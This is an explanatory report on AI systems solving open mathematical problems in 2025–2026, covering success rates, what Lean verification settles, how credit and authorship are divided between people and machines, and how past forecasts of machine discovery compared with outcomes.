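OpenAI's October success rate, counting partial progress, was 372 out of about 4,000 attempts, or 9%. The company claimed full solutions for 63% of the 372 problems, which is about 234, or 6% of all attempts. The three withdrawals barely change these figures.

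| Test | Problems | What counts as success | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aletheia, December 2025 | 700 Erdős problems | New answer to at least part of the problem | 4 | 0.6% |
| A later DeepMind agent, May 2026 | 353 Erdős problems | Resolution | 9 | 2.5% |
| First Proof, June 2026 | 10 with unpublished answers | Passing answer from at least one of four systems | 7 | 70% |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | About 4,000 open problems | Full solution or progress | 372 | 9% |
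| OpenAI, October 2026 | The same problems | Full solution | About 234 | 6% |

A list of successes can't provide such a rate, because the same list could come from a model that nearly always succeeds or one that nearly always fails. For example, if the rumour about 500 attempts was right, August's ten problems were 2% of those Astra tried, yet Fable then solved 50% of the ten that Alpöge gave it. Fable's rate was higher because it had an easier set of problems, all of which Astra had already shown an AI could solve, and not because it was 25 times better at mathematics.

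The rates in the table also depend heavily on who chose the problems. The later DeepMind agent worked only on Erdős problems already stated in formal logic. First Proof's problems all had short proofs. OpenAI compiled its own list of 4,000 problems, and a list with more obscure or more famous ones would have given a different figure. Leech and colleagues mention that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% rate.

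A fixed public list of open problems avoids some of this trouble. *About FrontierMath* describes one, built by the research group Epoch AI, that also grades the problems by importance. Around the time of the August release, AI systems had solved three of the list's 50 problems, mostly less interesting ones.

With more computing, the model could make progress on more than 9% of the problems. OpenAI used about three hours of computing on an average result, and the zeta function proof suggests that using more can help. Researchers also don't need a high success rate if attempts are cheap. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that an average October result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost the same, 4,000 attempts would cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,000 to $11,000 for each problem on which the model made progress. A salaried mathematician could easily cost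 more than that in a month.

A low success rate creates a lot of work when people have to find the good answers by hand. Of the 200 answers from Aletheia that mathematicians could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, and the first round of grading alone took until 21 December.

### What does a Lean check settle?

Formal verification, such as a Lean check, can remove much of that work. If Lean accepts a proof, the theorem is true as written, regardless of the proof's length or who or what produced it. Machines had proved theorems before, as EQP did with the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but Lean can check proofs from almost any part of mathematics.

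Lean cannot check whether the theorem as written is the one mathematicians wanted, so a person who understands the problem has to compare the formal statement with the original question. Aletheia's fifty pointless answers were valid proofs of the wrong statements, and Lean would have accepted faithful translations of them. The comparison is fairly easy for the zeta function result, because the statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition from Lean's public library. A theorem that needs many new definitions leaves more room for mistakes.

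About 42% of OpenAI's October results came with a complete Lean proof. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking this is far less work than reading hundreds of proofs, but it still takes experts in each field.

Lean also has no record of who proved a result first, so Erdős problem 728 needed a search for earlier solutions as well as a logical check. A formal proof of problem 333 would have been correct even though the problem had been solved 48 years earlier. Lean doesn't check citations either, so it would not have caught the borrowed wording in First Proof. It accepts a valid proof whether a person supplied the key idea or only typed in the question.

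### Does AI mainly find counterexamples?

Many of the early successes were counterexamples, single exceptions that disprove a general claim. They included the unit-distance result and Fable's disproof of the Jacobian conjecture, which Alpöge had obtained before the August release. This made it reasonable to suspect that AI was good at searching for strange objects but weaker at the long arguments needed to prove that something is always true.

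The later results don't support that suspicion. In December 2026 djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and looked at how people and machines had resolved them. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of the human results of the past decade. OpenAI's October release included counterexamples for 78 of its 372 problems, or 21%.

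djbinder also found that mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the 100 most-discussed problems in the previous six months. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had produced four. A ranking by mentions measures how much attention a problem gets, which isn't the same as its difficulty or importance. Still, these are problems that many mathematicians had cared about, so obscurity can't explain why they had stayed open, as it did for some of the Erdős problems that Aletheia answered.

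The number of remaining open problems is a better measure of progress than of autonomy. djbinder attributes the recent solutions to AI systems or to people with heavy AI assistance, and both kinds of solution reduce the number equally.

AI mathematics clearly draws heavily on existing ideas, but the October papers combine them in ways nobody had before. The mathematician Roman Sauer told Proofs and Prompts that the papers use one of his favourite tricks, replacing a geometric space with an object from another field, in solutions to two completely different problems. He called the solutions "deeply creative" and said that mathematicians, too, apply the same few tricks again and again.

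### What do people still do?

Of the seven steps of research, AI systems are now most autonomous in devising an approach and testing whether it works, which in mathematics means finding a proof. In most of the October results, people apparently contributed nothing to this step after the prompt.

People still do most of the work of posing problems. Every problem in these releases came from a mathematician, and the wording often took skill. Erdős stated some of his problems ambiguously, and Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each before anyone could give it to a model. A company that tries thousands of problems at once no longer needs much judgement about which are solvable, but it still relies on people to come up with worthwhile ones.

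There is little evidence on whether AI could also find good conjectures and definitions. Abouzaid and colleagues consider this at least as important as proving theorems, but in June they had no concrete proposal for testing it. Machines have shown some ability to do it. Graffiti's conjectures kept graph theorists busy in the 1980s, and after Aletheia solved Erdős problem 1051, it helped mathematicians generalise the result for a research paper.

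After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." Mathematicians had in a sense asked for it by publishing the problems and sometimes offering prizes for solutions. But they had not chosen which problems a company would tackle, or when it would release hundreds of answers at once. Aaronson (2026) had no sympathy with the complaint in *The Mathocalypse*, and imagined G. H. Hardy asking Ramanujan who had requested all those identities.

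People may need longer to explain the proofs than the machines needed to find them. In 2016 the computer scientist Henry Yuen proved a theorem about games in which two players share quantum particles. If the players can't be sure of winning one round, their chance of winning *n* rounds played at once shrinks at least at a polynomial rate, such as 1/*n*, as *n* grows. Yuen always meant to return to the question of whether it shrinks exponentially, as 1/2ⁿ does, and in August Astra proved that it does. Yuen recognised his own paper as the starting point and thought he might be able to check the calculations in an afternoon. But he couldn't tell from the proof, or from OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning, why anyone would have thought of trying this approach.

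Some mathematicians now do this kind of explaining by choice. Wouter van Doorn, who works in customer service and solves Erdős problems in his spare time, said that AI is clearly better at mathematics than he is. He simplifies and generalises its ideas into proofs he finds easier to read. According to Bloom, many people skip this step and post papers of 100 to 200 pages that an AI has written and checked, and "no human is going to read it."

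Aaronson expects that if mathematicians understood the new ideas in all 372 sets of October results, they would find many other uses for them, some practical. He sees this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of mathematics, unless people are happy to leave the understanding to AI as well. Testing whether AI can take over the understanding is harder than testing whether it can prove a theorem, because no program can check an explanation the way Lean checks a proof.

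## How has credit been divided between people and machines?

For most of the history of machine discovery, people received the formal credit for what their programs found. In August 2026 OpenAI credited its model with ten new results, while journals, the US patent office and thousands of mathematicians held that only people can be authors or inventors. Much of the disagreement arises because people use credit for different purposes, such as deciding who is responsible for an error or who may own an invention. An author list is therefore weak evidence of how much a machine contributed.

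### DENDRAL's builder and its chemist

The public came to credit DENDRAL to Edward Feigenbaum and Joshua Lederberg, according to *A Brief History of AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026). Lederberg already had a Nobel Prize, and Feigenbaum was looking for a scientific problem on which to test his ideas about machine reasoning. Their fame overshadowed Bruce Buchanan, who by this account built the system, and Carl Djerassi, whose knowledge of chemistry made its rules credible. The review describes a recurring pattern in which visionaries and famous scientists get the credit while the people who build the systems get little recognition.

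That is one reviewer's judgement about reputations. The author lists divided credit more fairly. The 1976 paper on Meta-DENDRAL's fragmentation rules listed Buchanan first and Djerassi last. Djerassi was famous for helping to develop the contraceptive pill, but he lacked recognition for DENDRAL.

In other cases, formal credit can be far from a full account of the work. For Adam, the same review singles out Larisa Soldatova, who developed a formal way to record the robot's experiments.

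| Result | Formal credit | A contribution that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation rules, 1976 | Seven human authors | Buchanan's programming and Djerassi's chemistry |
| Robbins conjecture, 1996 | William McCune, who wrote EQP | Steve Winker's earlier lemma |
| Yeast gene functions, 2009 | King and colleagues | Soldatova's record-keeping |
| Protein structures, 2020 | A Nobel Prize for Hassabis and Jumper | Decades of laboratory measurements |
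| Ten mathematical results, August 2026 | OpenAI's model, for the arguments | Earlier papers, such as Henry Yuen's |

### Why a percentage is unstable

Lenat's 60/40 split with EURISKO was a guess. Game theory has a more systematic method, the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Each party's share is the amount it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every order in which the parties could join.

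One person and one machine can be ordered in only two ways. The table compares a case in which neither can achieve anything alone with one in which the person alone could achieve 40% of the result.

| What they could do alone | Party | Adds if the person joins first | Adds if the machine joins first | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither can do anything | Person | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Neither can do anything | Machine | 100 | 0 | 50% |
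| The person can reach 40% | Person | 40 | 100 | 70% |
| The person can reach 40% | Machine | 60 | 0 | 30% |

The machine's share falls from 50% to 30%, even though it might do the same work in both cases. The drop depends on what the person could have done without the machine, which nobody observed. This is hard to estimate for a fleet of imaginary warships, and harder for a theorem, because it is unclear what 40% of a proof would be.

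The split also depends on how you count the parties. Suppose DENDRAL's results required Buchanan, Djerassi and the program, and no two could have achieved anything without the third. Each would get a third of the credit, leaving the people with two thirds. If you count Buchanan and Djerassi as one team, the program's share rises to half, even though the work is the same.

None of these figures measures autonomy, because the Shapley value does not depend on which steps the machine carried out by itself. A person who types in a question and does nothing else gets 50% of the credit if the machine could not have started without the question. A microscope also gets 50% if its user could not have seen the cell without it.

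Credit is more informative when it specifies who contributed what. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which offers guidance for research in information theory, suggests crediting distinct components where possible, such as a lemma, a counterexample or the reduction of one problem to another. For the Robbins conjecture, Winker would get credit for the reduction and EQP for the search that finished the proof. Where contributions are harder to separate, describing each side's role in the whole paper may be the best option. The guidance also distinguishes finding a result from checking it, so a key lemma supplied by AI remains an AI-assisted contribution even after the authors have verified it.

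### Authorship and responsibility

The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has listed his computer as a co-author for decades, under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. Several journal papers listed ChatGPT as an author soon after its release in November 2022. Most scientific publishers and journals have since banned this.

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend the ban by distinguishing between causing something and being morally responsible for it. A three-year-old who breaks a plate in a shop has caused the damage, but we don't hold the child morally responsible, because children that young can't make decisions based on moral principles. They argue that current AI systems can't either. A system may therefore have caused a discovery, but it can't answer for fabricated data or give valid consent to publication.

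The ban on AI authorship leaves a paper with no eligible author when an AI has done nearly all the work and no person has done enough to qualify. Resnik and colleagues would prevent this by requiring people to contribute more from the start. Failing that, someone could audit the data or repeat an experiment. This might improve the paper, but checking a proof afterwards doesn't make a person its discoverer. Granting authorship for such checks would also make autonomous results look like collaborations, so a forecaster who relied on author lists would underestimate how much the machines had done.

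King would separate credit from legal responsibility. He thinks an AI system should receive substantive credit if it produced the essential new hypothesis, the decisive experiment or proof, and the central interpretation, and if the discovery probably would not have happened without the system. A microscope could meet the last condition but not the others.

OpenAI also separated credit from responsibility when it released Astra's ten results in August 2026. It wrote that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI "would misrepresent both the system's contribution" and the nature of real human intellectual work. Its staff took responsibility for the proofs' correctness. Google DeepMind's Aletheia team lists only people as authors, so two equally autonomous proofs could be credited very differently.

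The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) supports the human-only rule. A working group wrote it after a conference at Leiden University, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. Its *Signatories* page later showed a count of 4,440. The declaration says credit and responsibility "should not be given to automated systems", because AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it. It makes human authors responsible for correctness and for complete citations. It says they should actively look for the sources that made a result possible and, if they can't attribute it satisfactorily, say so in the paper.

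The appeal to collective labour is a good reason to cite the mathematicians whose ideas a model used, but not to name an employee as the author of a proof the employee did not devise. The declaration does not say whom to credit when the only person directly involved typed in someone else's question.

In *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Caparelli Piochi seeks a middle course by proposing four levels of AI contribution, each with its own form of credit.

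| Level | Example | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | AlphaFold | A citation or mention in the methods section |
| Assistant | A language model used for brainstorming | An acknowledgement with details of the model |
| Collaborator | AI co-scientists | A structured statement of what the AI contributed |
| Autonomous discoverer | Autonomous laboratories | A mandatory AI contributor section, plus a statement of which people are accountable |

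The AI is not an author at any level. If nobody can follow its reasoning, the human authors are accountable for how they tested the result and for deciding to publish it.

This scheme is better than a single "AI used" box, which treats a grammar check and a machine-generated hypothesis alike. But it treats autonomy and intellectual contribution as rising together, and its own examples suggest they don't. It puts AlphaFold at the lowest level despite the scientific value of its predictions, and autonomous laboratories at the highest, even though A-Lab worked on targets that people gave it and relied mostly on published recipes. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) proposes recording the extent and autonomy of AI involvement at each stage of research, alongside the human roles, which would be more useful to forecasters.

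Caparelli Piochi also considers an autonomous system that makes a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, and argues that people would still be the authors, just as prizes go to the scientists who built a telescope rather than to the telescope. The comparison fits AlphaFold, whose builders won the prize. It fits less well when an amateur uses ChatGPT on an Erdős problem, because OpenAI built the system and the amateur only chose the problem.

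### Inventors under US patent law

US patent law also recognises only people, but for a different reason. An inventor must have conceived the invention, which means having formed a definite idea of the complete, working thing. The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) treats AI systems as tools, like laboratory equipment, even if they generate ideas. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) instructs examiners to reject the claims in any application that lists an AI system as an inventor.

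The guidance replaced a February 2024 version that used the courts' test for joint inventors to assess people's contributions to AI-assisted inventions. The USPTO now reserves that test for cases with two or more people, since an AI system cannot be a joint inventor. Rich and Borella (2025) explain on the website Patent Docs that the underlying law had not changed. The USPTO's new leadership wanted examiners to be more flexible and more willing to grant patents.

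Suppose a chemist asks an AI system for a molecule that blocks a certain enzyme, and the system designs one. The request itself isn't conception, because a general goal or research plan does not count. The chemist may understand every detail of the finished design, but the guidance does not specify whether that counts as conceiving it. If it doesn't, the molecule may have no inventor under US law. Applicants have a strong incentive to avoid that outcome, and the USPTO generally presumes that the people they name are the real inventors. A human name on a patent is therefore poor evidence that a person conceived the invention.

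### What companies and researchers gain

AI companies benefit from giving the machine as much credit as possible, because they sell access to it. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, complained of a "severe misalignment" between the companies' goals and those of their field. Howlett (2026) describes the companies as racing to solve the most famous problems to show off their models, in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion of their discipline*.

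Researchers have the opposite incentive. In *The Leiden Declaration*, profbachman points out that a mathematician may spend years on one theorem and get nothing directly except a line on a CV. Promotions, grants and invitations depend on getting credit for the theorem. Caparelli Piochi argues that denying AI any formal credit encourages researchers to hide its role, and cites a study of 950,000 papers. The study estimated that language models had contributed to 9–16% of the papers, while fewer than 3% disclosed it.

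Disclosure may be more common in mathematics now. De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, checked 152 new papers in two areas of mathematics from one week in September 2026. Authors reported using AI for the mathematics in 53 of them, or 35%, and explicitly said they had used none in six. Another 85 had no statement, so their authors may or may not have used AI. De Bie thinks 35% is probably an underestimate. Even so, many mathematicians evidently disclose AI's help when they could have left it out.

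These incentives conflicted that month over the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that solutions to the equations can break down in finite time, resolving one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had spent almost a year on closely related problems, using both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. OpenAI had started its own attempt on 1 September, after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved. Mills (2026) reports in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* that the company used about 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars.

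OpenAI says it offered the pair a joint announcement that would recognise their priority. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI offered him sole authorship and would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. If this is accurate, OpenAI was willing to name a person as the author of its model's proof five weeks after calling such claims of authorship a misrepresentation.

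Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on drafts that he and Alpöge had put into its coding tool, Codex. Mestre had a similar worry about drafts he had given Claude. OpenAI said that nobody had looked up the pair's data and that the two proofs differed significantly. But Willison (2026) notes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI could not rule out that anonymised data from their sessions had helped improve its models.

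Willison also suggests that merely knowing an unpublished solution exists may be enough to make a company spend millions on finding one. The rumour gave OpenAI a reason to try these problems that week. Even if its agents did all the mathematics, OpenAI set them to work partly because other people had succeeded, and an author list doesn't record that.

### People missing from both accounts

Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story. They got this recognition because the problem was famous enough for journalists to ask experts where the ideas had come from. If a result is one of several hundred released on the same day, perhaps nobody will ask where its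 ideas came from.

The company can then credit its model and the user can claim the result, without either mentioning the person whose idea the model used. Language models often omit their sources, even ones they have just looked up. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a finding that leading models with web search gave no attribution in more than 30% of their responses. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) warns that if original work brings less recognition, researchers will do less of it and recombine existing ideas instead. This prediction comes from economic theory, and the effect may be small among researchers motivated mainly by curiosity.

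*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests having software read a discovery's provenance record and automatically send each contributor a small royalty whenever the discovery earns money. This could work for papers an agent opened and steps a person carried out. But if the model had absorbed an idea during training, the record might not show who thought of it.

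## How good have forecasts of machine discovery been?

Forecasters have predicted machine discoveries both too early and too late. In 1958 two founders of artificial intelligence predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem within ten years. It took between 18 and 68 years, depending on how much the computer had to do by itself. In 2023 AI researchers expected it to take 27 years to build a machine that could solve a famous open problem, but it took about three years.

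### Simon and Newell's ten years

Herbert Simon, who later worked on BACON, and Allen Newell had some reason for optimism. With Cliff Shaw, they had written the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems in logic. According to Colton's *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics*, it proved 38 of the 52 theorems they gave it from Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. One of its proofs was more elegant than the book's. Russell wrote to Simon that he was willing to believe machinery could do everything in deductive logic. Newell, Shaw and Simon submitted an article about the elegant proof, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected it because it listed the program as a co-author.

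In 1958, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) reprints their full list of ten-year predictions, which also included a computer becoming world chess champion and a computer writing music that critics would take seriously. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after the deadline. It is harder to say when the theorem prediction came true.

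The first candidate for a machine discovery is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that regions that share a border have different colours. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken drew up a list of about 1,500 arrangements of regions, at least one of which would have to appear in any map that needed a fifth colour. A computer then spent about 1,200 hours checking that none of them could appear in the smallest such map, so no such map exists. Nobody could check the whole proof by hand, but Appel and Haken had devised the argument, and the computer only worked through the cases.

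EQP did more for the Robbins conjecture in 1996, because it found the missing argument itself. Colton still did not count it, arguing in 2002 that EQP had proved an important theorem but had not discovered it, and that Graffiti had not proved the important conjectures it discovered. Other programs had both discovered and proved results, but only less important ones, such as single equations from which all of group theory follows. Colton thought the prediction failed mainly because it assumed, without saying so, that the computer would act autonomously.

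Even the results of 2026 may not meet that standard, since people had posed the problems. Alpöge's account of the Riemann hypothesis proof, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also describes a collaboration. Alpöge led the work towards combining two ideas and found the right setting for them, and Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. The less famous unit-distance result from May is better evidence of autonomy, because OpenAI's model apparently found the whole proof.

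| What the computer must do by itself | First event that qualifies | Years after the 1968 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Carry out a step that people could not | Four-colour theorem, 1976 | 8 |
| Find the decisive argument after people have simplified the problem | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 28 |
| Find the whole proof after people have chosen the problem | Unit distances, 2026 | 58 |
| Think of an important theorem and prove it | No clear case | |

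The third reading seems fairest, because mathematicians give full credit to people who prove someone else's conjecture. On that reading, Simon and Newell were right about what computers would do, but it took about seven times as long as they predicted.

Colton's own forecast was more accurate. Colton thought a computer was unlikely to discover and prove an important theorem soon unless mathematicians began to use and improve the tools, and no computer did so for two decades. But Colton also thought autonomous discovery would require more research on programs that form concepts and conjectures, as AM had. The results of 2026 came from general language models instead. Colton also relayed a more optimistic prediction, that volunteers pooling their computers would find a prime number with a billion digits by 2010. The largest prime known that year had about 13 million digits.

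### Forecasts with dates

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. The most common prediction was 15 to 25 years away. Experts' predictions were much like both non-experts' predictions and older ones that had already failed, which is a good reason to distrust any one expert's date. But these were public statements that somebody had thought worth collecting, and people with striking views are more likely to make them. They were also about human-level AI in general, so they can't show how well anyone forecasts a particular discovery.

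Surveys avoid some of these problems by putting the same question to many people. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 machine-learning researchers. One question was when AI would routinely and autonomously prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, "including generating the theorems to prove". The 31 researchers who were asked this question gave a 50% chance of it happening by about 2059.

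Forecasts from very small groups can be very unreliable. In one part of a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022), only two people estimated when AI would have an even chance of proving publishable theorems. One said in three and a half years, and the other said in 40.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) had a much larger sample. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers responded, which gave about 250 answers for each task. The respondents brought the date for publishable theorems forward to 2045. They also gave dates for two tasks that a machine would have to do "without more input from humans": solving a problem from a list of famous unsolved ones, and turning a one-sentence research question into a machine-learning paper good enough for a leading conference.

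The other forecasts in the table come from three kinds of source, two of which are a 2022 tournament and a panel of 339 experts. The tournament had 169 participants, some of them experts and others superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the expert panel and gives its forecast for 2040, and Bazir's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030* gives its forecast for 2030.

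The third source is Metaculus, a website where anyone can forecast. Several of its questions are about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. They include clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, isinlor's *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (2020) and Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024).

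| Milestone | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publishable theorems, including thinking of them | Even odds by 2059 (2016 survey) or 2045 (2023 survey) | Proofs in 2026; little evidence on thinking of theorems |
| A famous open problem, without more human input | Even odds by 2050 (2023 survey) | September 2026 |
| A machine-learning paper for a leading conference | Even odds by 2042 (2023 survey) | Probably 2025 or 2026 |
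| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts (2022) | July 2025 |
| A Millennium problem, with AI solving it or helping substantially | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 (expert panel, 2025) | September 2026 |
| A Millennium problem solved by AI before July 2025 | 1% (Metaculus) | Did not happen |
| AI solves the next Millennium problem | 38% (Metaculus, November 2025) | It did, in September 2026 |
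| AI solves a Millennium problem independently and a journal publishes the proof | Median of December 2035 (Metaculus, June 2026) | Proof in September 2026 |

### How much human help do the questions allow?

Some of these outcomes depend on how much human help a question allows. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations closely fits the 2023 survey's wording. The company gave its model all six remaining Millennium problems, and the model solved one, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). Journalists found it harder to decide whom to credit. Quanta Magazine credited AI in the headline of *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but credited "mathematicians at OpenAI" in the article's one-sentence summary.

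The expert panel's question avoids this difficulty by also counting substantial help from AI. Five mathematicians who specialise in the problem's field would judge how much AI had helped, as a superforecaster discusses in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The last Metaculus question in the table is much stricter. It requires an AI "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal, so the same proof could satisfy the panel's question years before it satisfies this one. The panel's 2025 forecast and the Metaculus date are therefore forecasts of different events.

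The forecast for machine-learning papers is the hardest to score, because Zochi's accepted paper from 2025 had a little human help and conference reviewers have not judged the papers ScientistTwo wrote by itself in 2026. Counting either system would put the achievement well before the forecast date of 2042.

### Why were the recent forecasts too late?

Nearly all the recent errors were underestimates of AI progress. Participants in the tournament also forecast AI scores on three standard benchmarks. Superforecasters assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that AI achieved, and 2.3% to olympiad gold. If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 3 in 100,000 based on these forecasts, and about 1 in 500 based on the experts' forecasts. But they weren't independent, because faster progress in language models would make all four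 more likely. The forecasters therefore probably made one large mistake about the speed of AI progress rather than four separate ones.

The forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in two other technologies. They expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as was actually captured, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it was. General caution about technology therefore can't explain their forecasts for AI.

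Question wording explains some, but not most, of the error in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey. They asked half the respondents for the year in which a milestone would reach a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. For machines outperforming people at every task, the first wording gave even odds in 17 years and the second in 34. The survey averaged the two. Even if better wording had halved the 27-year forecast for solving a famous open problem, the predicted date would still have been about 2037. Only 15% of the researchers contacted responded, and nobody knows whether the others would have given earlier dates.

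People with much more recent information were also surprised. OpenAI's Noam Brown said of the six Millennium problems, "We didn't expect it to solve any." *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that the central estimate on Metaculus was 2035 days before Alpöge announced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Mowshowitz adds that the Metaculus estimate had been in the 2040s as recently as July. Many users rarely update their forecasts, so the site's average probably lagged behind active forecasters' views. This lag can't explain Tao's date, which he gave after OpenAI's model had proved a weaker version of the hypothesis.

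AI was no better than people at forecasting machine discovery. When someone asked Claude for the chance of a proof within about 40 days, it answered 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

Some forecasts were closer. The 1% chance of an AI solving a Millennium problem before July 2025 was sensible, and Metaculus users later gave AI a 38% chance of solving the next one, which was not far from even odds. In 2019, when the language model GPT-2 could barely count to five, the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that a very similar program with a thousand times more data and computing power would manage long sums. He was right, and he based his prediction on what more training might do rather than on the history of claims about AI.

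Forecasters may now be overcorrecting. In the week of the Riemann proof, traders on a real-money market raised the chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP, another Millennium problem, is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but that the jump was an overreaction. One surprising proof is good evidence that other hard problems may be solved sooner than expected, but much weaker evidence that a particular one will be solved within about a year.

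### The Nobel Turing Challenge

The best-known target for science as a whole is the Nobel Turing Challenge, which the biologist Hiroaki Kitano proposed. It aims to develop, by 2050, AI systems that can automate discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. King wrote in 2026, "Progress is ahead of schedule."

That judgement is fair for individual research skills, since machines have reached several milestones about two decades before researchers expected. It is harder to defend for the goal itself. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, where progress has been fastest, and the prize for AlphaFold went to people for their method. King also writes that human scientists are still better at identifying questions that are "important rather than merely tractable", a skill a system would need to make such discoveries by itself.

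A goal is also different from a forecast. Kitano could aim for 2050 without believing it was the most likely date, so reaching the goal early would not prove that anyone had been too pessimistic. King's judgement would be easier to test if someone specified what a system on schedule should have achieved by 2030 or 2040.

### Can past claims supply a base rate?

Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is how often something has happened in similar cases. For machine discovery, a base rate would have given a poor forecast for 2026. Under Laplace's rule of succession, something that has not happened in *n* years has a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening next year. No computer found the whole proof of an important open problem in the 68 years from 1958 to 2025, so the rule gives 1/70, or 1.4%, for 2026. The rule treats 1958 and 2025 as equally good evidence about 2026, even though computers,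 methods and budgets had changed enormously.

A base rate for claims would instead be the share of discovery claims that turn out to be false or exaggerated, but nobody has a complete list from which to calculate it. People remember the claims that became famous or caused a scandal. Suppose 80 of 100 claims hold up, and people remember a tenth of those and half of the 20 that fail. They will remember eight good claims and ten bad ones, and conclude that more than half of all claims fail, when the true figure is 20%.

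Selection can also make the record look too good. Langley's seven cases were all successes, and companies rarely announce the problems their models failed to solve. These opposing biases don't cancel out predictably. A better estimate would need a list that someone drew up before knowing the outcomes, such as every discovery claim in a few journals and company announcements over one year.

Some of the old problems also depended on methods that researchers no longer use. AM stalled when edits to short Lisp programs stopped producing useful concepts, which is not a reason to expect the same of a language model. But earlier work undermined claims of novelty for AM, Adam, A-Lab and GPT-5, four systems with almost nothing in common. Whether a result is new depends on what other people have already done, so changing the method doesn't remove this problem. The record is therefore more useful for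 judging claims of novelty than for predicting what machines will be able to do.

A sceptic can make a good case for the record. Someone who bet each year from 1958 to 2026 that no machine would autonomously prove an important theorem would have won 68 times and lost once, in 2026. Past claims also show where to look for flaws in new ones. Checking for those flaws would have raised doubts about the ten Erdős problems in October 2025, and it raises fair questions about Claude's enzyme system. The sceptic can add that the great change came in mathematics, where Lean can check a proof, while laboratory discoveries still need slow experiments and a person who knows the literature.

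The case against relying on the record is stronger for questions about dates. Winning 68 bets is of little use if the one loss was on the event that mattered. The rule behind those bets would also have produced nearly the same forecast in 1990 as in early 2026, so nobody could have used it to see that things were changing. In September 2024 the AI critic Gary Marcus accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might solve the Riemann hypothesis. Solving it took about two years. The false claim about GPT-5 and the ten Erdős problems could mislead people in the same way. It was a good reason to check OpenAI's next announcement carefully, but it was almost no evidence about what the next model could prove. Seven months later, a model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture.

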